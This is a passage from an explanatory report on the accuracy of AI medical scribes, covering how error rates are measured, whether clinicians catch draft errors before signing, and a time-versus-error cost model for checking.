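Errors tend to cluster in the same notes, so the true share of notes with errors would be lower than that. The calculation still shows that the same scribe could make errors in 1.47% of sentences and about a third of notes.

The two Asgari figures aren't directly comparable either, because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and hallucinations per note sentence, and a transcript is much longer than a note. A 2,000-word consultation might contain 200 sentences. At 3.45%, about seven of them would contain something that the note wrongly left out, compared with an average of 0.44 hallucinations in the 30-sentence note. Omissions would then outnumber hallucinations by about 16 to one, although the ratio of the percentages is little more than two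 to one.

A third common unit is each error type's share of all errors. Omissions made up 76.3% of errors in the Anderson study, compared with 23.1% in the census. These shares don't measure how often a scribe omits something, because a scribe that stopped hallucinating would have a higher share of omissions even if it omitted no more than before.

| What the researchers counted | Study | Result |
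|---|---|---|
| Sentences in the note with a hallucination | Asgari | 1.47% |
| Sentences in the transcript with omitted information | Asgari | 3.45% |
| Notes with at least one omission | Taylor and colleagues | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least one omission | Fox and colleagues | 15.4% |
| Errors that were omissions | Anderson | 76.3% |
| Errors that were omissions | Fox and colleagues | 23.1% |

Taylor's and Fox's teams got similar results when they both counted notes with an omission. Their methods had little else in common, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

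The other big difference is how strict reviewers are about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues tested this on 115 of their notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to. They then gave Claude Opus 5 the same notes and transcripts with a looser instruction, which was to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

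| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, original instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, original instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with GPT-5.4 to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, looser instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%, and almost every note had at least one upheld error. Using GPT-5.5 alone with the original instruction would have doubled the headline rate.

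Many of the extra errors were record-keeping problems, so the 96.5% figure does not mean that share of the notes was dangerous. For example, the three models together upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading with the original instruction, while Claude Opus 5 upheld 88.5% with the looser one. A clinician might well want to move that text, but leaving it there would rarely harm a patient. The original instruction makes a model look for reasons to reject candidate errors, so it will also reject some real ones. Neither instruction gives the true error rate, and which result is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know about harm or tidiness.

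Strictness also helps explain the low share of omissions in the census. A wrong dose is easy to verify against the transcript, but omissions are more open to argument. The models upheld 32.2% of candidates about doses and measurements, 24.6% of those about invented content and only 6.1% of those about omissions. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, they had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician might still call a drug missing from the medication list an omission, even if another paragraph mentions it. Language models are also worse at noticing missing content than invented content.

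Two vendors' research teams found similar effects with their own products, again according to Fox and colleagues. One team's hallucination rate fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it stopped counting clinically reasonable inferences. The other team found errors in 24.4% of notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when clinicians checked the same notes unaided. Clinicians also often disagree about individual cases. When ten clinicians judged whether possible documentation errors were real, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

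This makes vendors' claims hard to compare. NHS England tells organisations to obtain an error rate from their supplier, but Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England sets no standard for measuring one. A hospital given error rates of 2% by one vendor and 20% by another can't tell which scribe is better without knowing what each vendor counted and who did the counting.

### Errors that patients found

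The UC Davis pilot and the census both counted errors in drafts before clinicians had corrected them. Patients usually see only the finished record or letter, so an error they find is normally an escaped error. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 stories about AI scribes from members of the public, and its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several such errors. One patient, who worked in health care, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The error was eventually corrected, but the patient found the experience traumatising, and staff called it a typo.

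Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, relays further cases that Healthwatch gave to the Guardian. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another replaced a drug with a similarly named one. A third recorded that a doctor had advised continuing to take Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. One summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

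These stories show that errors of the kinds in the census do get past clinicians. They don't show how often, because people chose whether to respond, and many of the stories concerned consent or privacy instead of errors. One person said that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Patients can find errors only if they read the record, and some errors are hard for them to recognize even then. Someone who has never taken Prozac will immediately notice a letter that says they have, but may have no way of knowing that a test result means the opposite of what the letter says.

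Healthwatch also commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, in which 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the output. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that official auditors have found similar faults, including in scribes recommended by the government of Ontario.

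### How accurate are clinicians' own notes?

An error rate for AI drafts means little without a rate for clinicians' own notes, because clinicians also forget things and write down the wrong dose. The census included no notes written by clinicians. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration made the most direct comparison, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. TechTarget attributes the study to *JAMA Network Open*, but UW Medicine (2026), where Reddy works, confirms that it appeared in *Annals*.

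Reddy's team recorded five simulated primary care visits. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings. According to NEJM Clinician, three clinicians wrote notes for each visit, and six raters scored all the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The raters used a modified PDQI-9, a scale for rating the quality of clinical notes. It covers ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, and has a maximum score of 50.

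The clinicians' notes scored higher on average in all five visits and on all ten qualities. The widest gap was in a visit about acute low back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3. epocrates reports that this recording had background noise.

The result is good evidence that a careful clinician can write a better note than a scribe's unedited draft, but weaker evidence about ordinary practice. The clinicians were taking part in a study, with no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. They also wrote from recordings of visits they hadn't attended, which could have made their notes worse. One or two of the 11 scribes may be good despite the group's average, but the team's contracts prevented it from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

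PDQI-9 scores can be unreliable. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of ratings for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, so a note's first score barely predicted its second. Reddy's team used six raters per visit, and rater disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of 23 points, but it makes small gaps harder to interpret. The scores also don't measure error rates, since a badly organised note can be entirely accurate.

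A less demanding comparison gave a more favorable result. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, tested six scribes on four simulated visits, using physicians' notes as a benchmark. They rated all six scribes' notes as good to excellent, although no scribe was consistently free of errors. Their scale had only three points (poor, good and excellent), so a note with some faults could still score well.

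In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits, as Fox and colleagues report. The result is notable because it is unfavourable to Suki, which makes the scribe and employed most of the team. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, perhaps partly because reviewers mistook real information for hallucinations when the physician had seen it or already knew it but nobody said it aloud.

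Ordinary medical records also contain many errors. Campbell (2025), in *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'*, reports a Healthwatch survey of 1,800 adults in England, in which almost one in four had found errors. Some records listed illnesses the patient had never had, and some errors led to missed tests or unnecessary medication. This figure isn't comparable with the 31.3% in the census, because it counts people who noticed an error anywhere in their records, possibly after many years of appointments. The survey does show that errors in NHS records don't necessarily come from scribes.

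Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether AI scribes make records more or less accurate than clinicians' own notes. That is a fair reading of the evidence on finished records. For unedited drafts, clinicians did better than the software in both comparisons that reported separate results for each.

### Noise, accents and other languages

The setting may affect accuracy more than the choice of product. Fox and colleagues cite an evaluation of four AI scribes in hospital services at an NHS trust in Oxford, where accuracy varied with the clinical workflow but not with the scribe.

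In Reddy's study, the gap between clinicians and scribes was wider for the visit with background noise and the visit where people wore masks. But there was only one visit of each kind, so something else about those visits, such as the medical problem, could have caused the wider gap. Ha's team tested interference more directly by adding sounds to its recordings, including typing, rustling paper, nearby conversations and a third person joining in. The nearby conversations and extra speakers made both transcripts and notes less accurate. Some scribes still produced excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, and others produced flawed notes from excellent transcripts.

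Two of Reddy's five visits included accented speech. TechTarget reports that the scribes performed less consistently than clinicians in visits with non-native English speakers and in visits with noise or masks. Andrews worries that such scribes could widen existing gaps in care, because patients who already have trouble making themselves understood would also get the worst notes. Those patients may also find it harder to spot an error in an English record.

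People with speech or communication differences may face the same problem. One patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes in the NHS app didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say. The patient also said that GPs had ignored two letters from a speech therapist about the patient's needs, so the doctor may have misunderstood too, even if the scribe also made errors. If so, checking the draft against the doctor's memory wouldn't have helped.

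In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey by Blease and colleagues, British GPs said that scribes saved time, but they also doubted the scribes' accuracy, especially in complex and multilingual consultations. The survey measured opinions, not errors. The main error counts can't show whether scribes are less accurate in multilingual consultations, because the census used only English ones. Three of Ha's six scribes supported other languages, one of them more than 50, but the team tested them only in English.

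## Do clinicians catch the errors before they sign?

Clinicians catch some errors in AI drafts but miss many, perhaps half or more. The figure is uncertain because the best evidence comes from tasks that resemble signing a clinical note but differ in important ways.

The most direct way to measure missed errors is a *planted-error study*, in which researchers put known errors into drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. Biro and colleagues published one in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, using draft replies to patients' messages rather than clinical notes.

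### Planted errors in replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website or app. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with these inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro's team came from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory, and it recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the method. The physicians received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts were faulty:

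- One misspelt the name of a drug.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. At least 13 missed any given error, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually subtle fault. Only five flagged the problem with the reply about the child.

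Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error. Those physicians had presumably read some of the text closely enough to want to change it. Editing a draft is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. These answers had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but almost all the physicians who gave them had just sent a patient a message with an error in it. This is a reason to be careful with studies, such as the UCLA trial, that ask clinicians how often they see errors in their drafts.

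The experiment included only 20 physicians, so the 13 misses are consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The patients were also fictitious, and a physician may read less carefully when an error can't harm anyone.

The result is even harder to apply to clinical notes, because some differences between the two tasks make errors in notes harder to catch and others make them easier. A patient's message is short and stays on the screen, so the reviewer can compare all of it with the reply, whereas a consultation is over by the time the clinician reads the note. But the clinician was there and knows which drug she chose, while the physicians in Biro's study had never met the patients.

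The errors also differ from those typical of AI scribes. Three of the four drafts contained bad medical advice, which a physician can spot only by thinking through the case again, whereas an AI scribe mostly records advice the clinician has already given. The planted error closest to a typical scribe error was a misspelt drug name, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed it too. The study is good evidence that practising physicians can miss a serious fault in a fluent draft, but it can't tell us how often they miss errors in notes.

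Physicians may also defer to AI drafts less at work than they did in the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they used before sending. Clinicians can guard against a poor draft by ignoring it and writing their own reply, but a simulation built around reviewing drafts may not show how often they do this.

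### What clinicians change in real notes

Records of real editing avoid the artificial setting, but nobody knows in advance which drafts contain errors. In the UC Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues obtained the scribe vendor's editing figures for 960 of the 7,545 notes. The vendor counted the words a physician added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the length of the finished note. The median was 9.0%, and the middle half of notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. Physicians left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

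One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words, while another changed 69.3%. Specialty may explain part of this difference, since the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), although the otolaryngology figure comes from only 21 notes.

The percentage of words changed in a note is a poor measure of how important the changes are. In a 444-word note, the average length in Anderson's simulated consultations, correcting "10 mg" to "5 mg" changes about 0.2% of the text. A physician who rewrites a long paragraph because she dislikes its style might change 20% without correcting the dose.

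Two studies at the University of California, Irvine, examined what clinicians changed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, compared drafts with finished text in 200 notes by 73 clinicians, who used one of two commercial scribes. Software marked 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements. The researchers grouped these into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and labelled them by subject. An edit could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The examples come from the researchers' coding guide.

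| Subject of the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% | "EEG not done" deleted |
| Symptoms | 30.3% | "Cramping" became "Cramping at night" |
| Medication | 27.3% | "Keppra one pump BID" became "Keppra 500 mg BID" (twice a day) |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% | "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy" |
| Past medical history | 18.9% | An earlier visit to a kidney specialist added |
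| Social circumstances | 17.8% | "lives with spouse" added |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% | "due to" became "likely due to" |

Clinicians changed the content of the drafts as well as the wording. Some edits appear to correct errors, such as one that changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit. Others added detail where the draft was vague. In one note, the clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug rash after a negative blood test.

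However, the study can't show how many errors the clinicians caught. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check which version was right, so some edits may have replaced a correct statement with a wrong one. They also sampled only edited notes, which leaves out the unedited ones, where a lapse in checking would be most likely.

For the second study, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, the same group interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge, most of them frequent users. Correcting facts was only one of their reasons for editing, and fewer of them mentioned it than any of the other main reasons:

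| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Make the note more professional and quicker to read | 26 |
| Add the precision and detail that the specialty needs | 25 |
| Meet billing, legal and evidential requirements | 25 |
| Correct factual errors | 17 |

These are counts of people, not edits, so they don't show how much editing each reason produced. But the examples show that some edits have nothing to do with mistakes by the software. A neurosurgeon adds how many weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried, because the insurer wants to see it before approving an operation. A clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, partly as legal protection in case it turns up later.

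The clinicians also described errors they had caught. During one visit, a nurse came in to ask about another patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe included their conversation in the note. Another draft made a drug for overactive bladder look like a treatment for urinary infections, as though the doctor had chosen the wrong drug. Several clinicians complained that the scribe turned their suspicions into firm diagnoses. One found that the draft recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless she said aloud that a test was meant to confirm it.

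Some clinicians had also restored omitted *pertinent negatives*, which are symptoms or risk factors that the patient has denied and whose absence helps to rule out a disease. Clinicians expect a note on chest pain to include whether the patient is short of breath, so an experienced clinician has a good chance of noticing if that is missing. She has no such expectation to alert her when the note omits an unusual detail specific to that conversation.

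### Why an edit rate does not measure vigilance

The vendor's figures, like the unedited notes in Hawaii, can't show whether a physician read an unedited draft carefully or signed it without reading it.

The UC Davis data suggest that many edits aren't corrections. Physicians there found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they assessed, yet they left only 14.9% of notes unedited. If the two samples are comparable, physicians edited at least half of all drafts without finding an error in them. A high edit rate can therefore reflect personal taste, and a low one can reflect simple visits or a physician who has learned to speak in a way the scribe records well. The physician in the pilot who changed only 1.9% of the words may have reviewed the notes carelessly or may have been especially good at using the software.

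Edit rates also don't measure how cautiously clinicians choose where to use the scribe. Some of the Irvine clinicians said they used it only for the sections of the note where they trusted it and wrote the rest themselves. Their edit rate for the sections it drafted might be low because they had already avoided the text most likely to be wrong.

Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking each physician's share of unedited notes over time as an early sign that the physician is checking less. This is more defensible than comparing physicians with one another, because it measures each against their own earlier habits. But the share of unedited notes would also rise if the scribe improved. To tell whether physicians were checking less or the scribe had improved, someone would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings.

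### Evidence that review can work

The most encouraging result comes from a Google study, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). It tested g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text message but leaves it to a physician to give any diagnosis or advice. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. After each interview, g-AMIE wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then reviewed and edited both, with the full transcript beside the note. The researchers told these physicians to work as if they were responsible for the patient.

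Some of g-AMIE's notes contained confabulations (hallucinations), but Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers were "consistently able to correct" them. Biro found the opposite. One plausible reason for the difference is that g-AMIE's overseers had the transcript on screen, so they could look up anything that seemed doubtful even though they hadn't been present at the interviews.

The evidence for this finding is limited, though. It comes from a qualitative reading of the edits, not a count of errors caught and missed. The confabulation rate was 12.5%, so if that refers to the 60 scenarios, the overseers had only seven or eight such notes to correct. The interviews also took place in writing, so the notes could not contain errors from misheard words.

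Independent physicians compared the notes before and after the overseers edited them and found no significant improvement in the quality of care. The edits failed to improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The raters approved of the overseer's final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and their usual complaint was that the overseer hadn't edited the note appropriately.

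One reason may be that the unedited notes were already good. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the overseers and the raters had different readers in mind. One physician might shorten a note for the patient, and another might mark it down for lacking detail that a colleague would need. The study does suggest that physicians can remove unsupported statements when they have the source in front of them, even if they don't improve the rest of the note.

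Older research on dictation software appears to show a much larger benefit. In their review for dentists, O'Kane and colleagues write that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures are the percentage of notes with at least one such error. Clinicians did only a small part of the reviewing.

The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two American health systems in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional medical transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou's team compared all three versions with its own careful transcript of the recording. The team classed an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly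 change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including through billing or legal proceedings.

| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed more than 90% of the significant errors. The physicians then cut the remaining 41 to 21, so about half of the significant errors that reached them remained after sign-off. That is somewhat better than the two thirds that Biro's physicians missed. The physicians also seem to have concentrated on the significant errors, because total errors fell by less than a third, from 461 to 328.

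A clinician with an AI scribe usually gets the draft straight from the software, so she has to do the work of both the transcriptionists and the physicians in Zhou's study. The comparison is imperfect because the 2016 software made far more errors than current products do, and most were wrong words in a text that the physician had composed. But those errors should have been easier for the physicians to catch, because they knew what they had dictated.

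### Why errors get through

Medical Economics reports that Biro's team lists several possible causes, including automation bias and the related *automation complacency*, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Most drafts in the experiment had no planted error, so each one that passed inspection gave the physicians a little more reason to relax. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention a *vigilance decrement*.

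If clinicians become more complacent as scribes become more reliable, the number of errors reaching the record will fall by less than the scribes' error rate. Suppose a scribe makes 100 serious errors and clinicians miss 40% of them. If a new version makes only 50 but clinicians miss 80%, then 40 errors still reach the record. These numbers are invented, and no study here measured how the miss rate changes as scribes improve.

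A plausible draft can also keep a physician from considering other diagnoses. Biro's team mentions confirmation bias, the tendency to see a suggestion as agreeing with one's own view, and functional fixedness, here the failure to consider another diagnosis once the AI's answer seems reasonable. In the reply about the child, "stomach bug" was a common and believable explanation. A physician writing the reply from scratch would have had to come up with a diagnosis herself and might have considered ketoacidosis, but with the draft in front of her, she only had to decide whether the suggestion sounded right.

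Biro's team also names burnout and workload as causes. Because all 20 physicians reviewed the same drafts in the same simulation, the experiment cannot show which cause contributed most to the missed errors.

In the notes studied by Zhou and colleagues, physicians removed about 60% of the nonsensical substitutions before signing, but less than a quarter of the deletions. Nonsensical substitutions, where the software had written something quite unlike what the physician said, fell from 31 to 12. Deletions, meaning missing words or phrases, fell from 174 to 133. Many of the missing words were trivial, and physicians might have noticed some and not bothered to restore them. Still, fluent text is easier to believe, and a sentence with a missing word may still read well, while nonsense interrupts the reader.

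One of those sentences concerned oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The physician had dictated 5 mg every four hours *as needed* for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician put it back. The signed note therefore listed a regularly scheduled dose, and nothing in the sentence looked wrong. Language models rarely write nonsense, so their drafts contain few of the errors that the physicians in Zhou's study were best at catching.

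Physicians can miss omissions even when they are marked. The transcriptionists left a blank with question marks wherever they couldn't make out a word, and the physician was supposed to fill it in. Sixteen of the 217 signed notes still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The physicians who signed those notes probably didn't read them carefully. Omissions are harder to notice in a scribe's draft, because nothing in the text marks where a diagnosis was left out.

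The clinician's memory of the visit may also have faded by the time she reads the draft. At UC Davis, a quarter of the physicians' assessments took place more than 21 hours after the visit. The physicians in Zhou's study typically signed a note about a day after it came back from the transcriptionist, and one note waited 146 days. After a delay like that, the physician may be relying on the draft to remember what happened, which leaves her nothing independent to check it against. It is reasonable to guess that delay causes reviewers to miss more errors, but none of these studies reports whether it did.

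Zhou and colleagues doubted that physicians had enough time to review their notes, even superficially. But more time wouldn't eliminate misses. Zhou's team had two people search the notes for errors, with an accurate transcript to compare against and no patients to see. In a sample that both marked, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found, although most of the missed errors were minor changes to ordinary words.

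### A rough estimate for 1,000 notes

If an AI scribe made serious errors in 5.3% of its notes, the rate in the UC Davis pilot, 53 of every 1,000 drafts would contain one. If clinicians missed two thirds of these errors, as physicians in Biro's study did, about 35 notes would enter the record with a serious error. If they missed about half, as physicians in Zhou's study did, about 27 would.

| Assumption | Notes with a serious error | Caught | Escaped |
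|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% faulty, two thirds missed | 53 | 18 | 35 |
| 5.3% faulty, half missed | 53 | 26 | 27 |

This calculation is only an illustration, because the 5.3% comes from clinical notes and the two thirds comes from replies to messages. The planted errors may also have been harder or easier to spot than a typical scribe error. Serious errors were more common among the drafts in Biro's study, at four in 18, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

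The 5.3% figure also leaves out any serious errors that physicians overlooked. It counts only those they noticed in draft notes from their own visits, when a form asked them to look for omissions and hallucinations. If they overlooked two thirds of the serious errors, 1,000 notes would contain about 159, of which physicians would catch 53 and miss 106.

That is probably too pessimistic, because the physicians knew from the form what to look for, and they knew what had happened in the visit. In routine work, clinicians don't fill out a form about hallucinations before each signature, so they probably catch fewer errors than the UC Davis physicians did in the exercise. An error they miss doesn't always harm the patient, because a pharmacist may question the dose, or the patient may read the note and object.

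## How much checking is worth the time it takes?

The longer a clinician spends checking an AI scribe's draft, the fewer errors she misses and the less time the scribe saves her. A trial that measures only time will therefore favour a scribe whose users barely check its drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes a way to count both the time saved and the errors missed. The paper is an October preprint by an independent researcher who works on AI software, and its model of checking has so far had only one small test, on AI reviewers.

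### Time saved and errors let through

Lijo imagines two analysts who each receive the same AI-drafted page of company figures, which would take 90 minutes to produce by hand. One checks it against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst has saved 84 minutes and the first only 56, but someone else will have to find the two figures the second analyst missed and deal with the consequences.

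Lijo therefore defines a pair of measures, both for finished work that the reviewer has already approved:

- *Time saved* is the share of the unaided working time that the tool removes: 1 − (average time with the tool ÷ average time without it).
- *Excess escaped errors* is the share of finished work that contains an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they work unaided.

For the second measure, an auditor has to examine both AI-assisted and unassisted work without knowing which is which. The result can be negative, because people make mistakes without AI too. The previous section's estimate of 27 to 35 faulty notes per 1,000 doesn't subtract the serious errors in notes that clinicians write themselves, so it isn't an estimate of excess errors.

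The *break-even cost* of an error is the minutes saved per task divided by the number of extra errors per task that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but only 60.0% got the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without GPT-4. The break-even cost is about 47 minutes, so the tool was worth using only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

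In the UCLA trial, the AI scribe Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note, or about 38 minutes per hundred notes. If it also let through one extra error per hundred notes, a rate invented for illustration, it would save time overall only if each extra error took less than 38 minutes to deal with on average. Correcting a wrong pronoun takes much less time than that, but treating a patient who took the wrong dose takes much more. The real rate of extra errors can't be calculated from the trial because nobody audited signed notes in both groups. This comparison also leaves out benefits other than time, such as the lower exhaustion that physicians reported.

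### A model of how long to check

Lijo's model treats checking as a search. It borrows its mathematics from work that B. O. Koopman did for the US Navy in the 1940s on how long to look for something that may not be there. The model has four quantities:

- *q*, the share of drafts with an error that matters
- *k*, the average time it takes to find such an error if there is one
- *R*, the time it takes to repair an error once found
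- *c*, the cost of an error that escapes, in minutes.

After *V* minutes of checking, the chance of having found an existing error is 1 − e^(−V/k). That is 63% after *k* minutes and 86% after twice as long, so each extra minute achieves less than the one before. Finding an error saves *c* − *R* minutes. At the start, a minute of checking saves *q*(*c* − *R*)/*k* minutes on average, so checking is worth starting only if

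q > k/(c − R).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Above it, the reviewer should continue until another minute of checking would save only a minute, which happens at

V = k × ln(q ÷ threshold).

At that point, the share of drafts with an undiscovered error has fallen to exactly the threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that finding an error takes a minute on average, repairing it takes another, and an escaped error leads to a loss of 121 minutes. The example sets *q* at 5.3%, the share of drafts in which physicians at UC Davis found a potentially serious error. The threshold is then 1/120, or 0.83%, and the best checking time is ln(6.36), or about 1.85 minutes. The table compares this with what happens if the reviewer is wrong about the scribe.

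| What the reviewer believes | Checking time per note | Escaped errors per 1,000 notes | Total cost per note, including escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few errors to be worth checking | None | 53 | 6.4 minutes |
| Error rate is 1.06%, a fifth of the true rate | 0.24 minutes | 42 | 5.3 minutes |
| Error rate is 5.3%, which is correct | 1.85 minutes | 8 | 2.9 minutes |
| Error rate is 26.5%, five times the true rate | 3.46 minutes | 2 | 3.7 minutes |

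At 240 words a minute, 1.85 minutes is long enough to read a 444-word note once. The reviewer who underestimates the error rate spends 14 seconds, enough for about 58 words, and lets through 4.2% of notes with a serious error. She looks more efficient because her measured saving is 1.6 minutes per note, or 32 minutes over a day of 20 patients. That is more than scribes saved in the Wisconsin, five-institution and Hawaii studies. Nothing suggests that those savings came from skimping on checks, but time measurements alone could not show whether they did.

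A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by a factor of five loses 0.8 minutes per note, while one who underestimates it by the same factor loses 2.4. A reviewer who is unsure how accurate a scribe is should therefore assume a higher error rate. The estimate that 5.3% of notes contain a serious error may also be too low. If the true rate is 15.9%, the pessimistic estimate in the previous section, 2.5% of notes will still contain a serious error after a 1.85-minute check, instead of 0.83%.

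The model also implies that a more accurate scribe may not produce better records. If the error rate halves to 2.65%, the best checking time falls to 1.16 minutes, which saves the reviewer time, but 0.83% of notes still contain an error after sign-off. Records improve only if the scribe's error rate drops below the threshold, errors become quicker to find, or missed errors do more harm.

The physicians in the Zhou and Biro studies missed between half and two thirds of errors. In the model, a reviewer misses half of errors after checking for 42 seconds and two thirds after checking for 24 seconds. Either real reviewers check too briefly or real errors take longer than a minute to find, and we can't tell which from the miss rates alone.

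Lijo tested some of the predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes for each lookup and 10 hours for each error it missed. When Lijo told it that 3% of drafts were faulty and the true rate was 30%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the 3% rate as unverified didn't help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the rate as unverified but still checked nothing.

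The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, since nine lookups take 27 minutes and a 3% chance of losing ten hours is an expected loss of only 18 minutes. The reviewer's mistake was relying on a false error rate. However, it almost always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual increase in checking. The experiment also isn't direct evidence about clinicians, who don't work with a stated penalty for each error.

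### Where the assumptions fail

The answer depends largely on how much harm an escaped error is judged to do, expressed as an equivalent amount of time. If that is about two hours, the best policy still lets through eight serious errors per 1,000 notes, or one every six working days for a physician who sees 20 patients a day. Anyone who finds this unacceptable is judging the harm to be greater. At 1,201 minutes, or about 20 hours, the threshold falls to 0.083% and the best checking time rises to 4.15 minutes. UCLA physicians without a scribe spent about that long on a whole note, so checking this carefully would use up most of the time the scribe saves.

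An average also hides how unevenly harm falls. If 99 out of 100 escaped errors each do harm equivalent to ten minutes of lost time, and the last does harm equivalent to 185 hours, the average is about 121 minutes. A clinician will mostly see the ten-minute errors and conclude that checking is hardly worthwhile. Some harms, such as a death, can't sensibly be measured in minutes.

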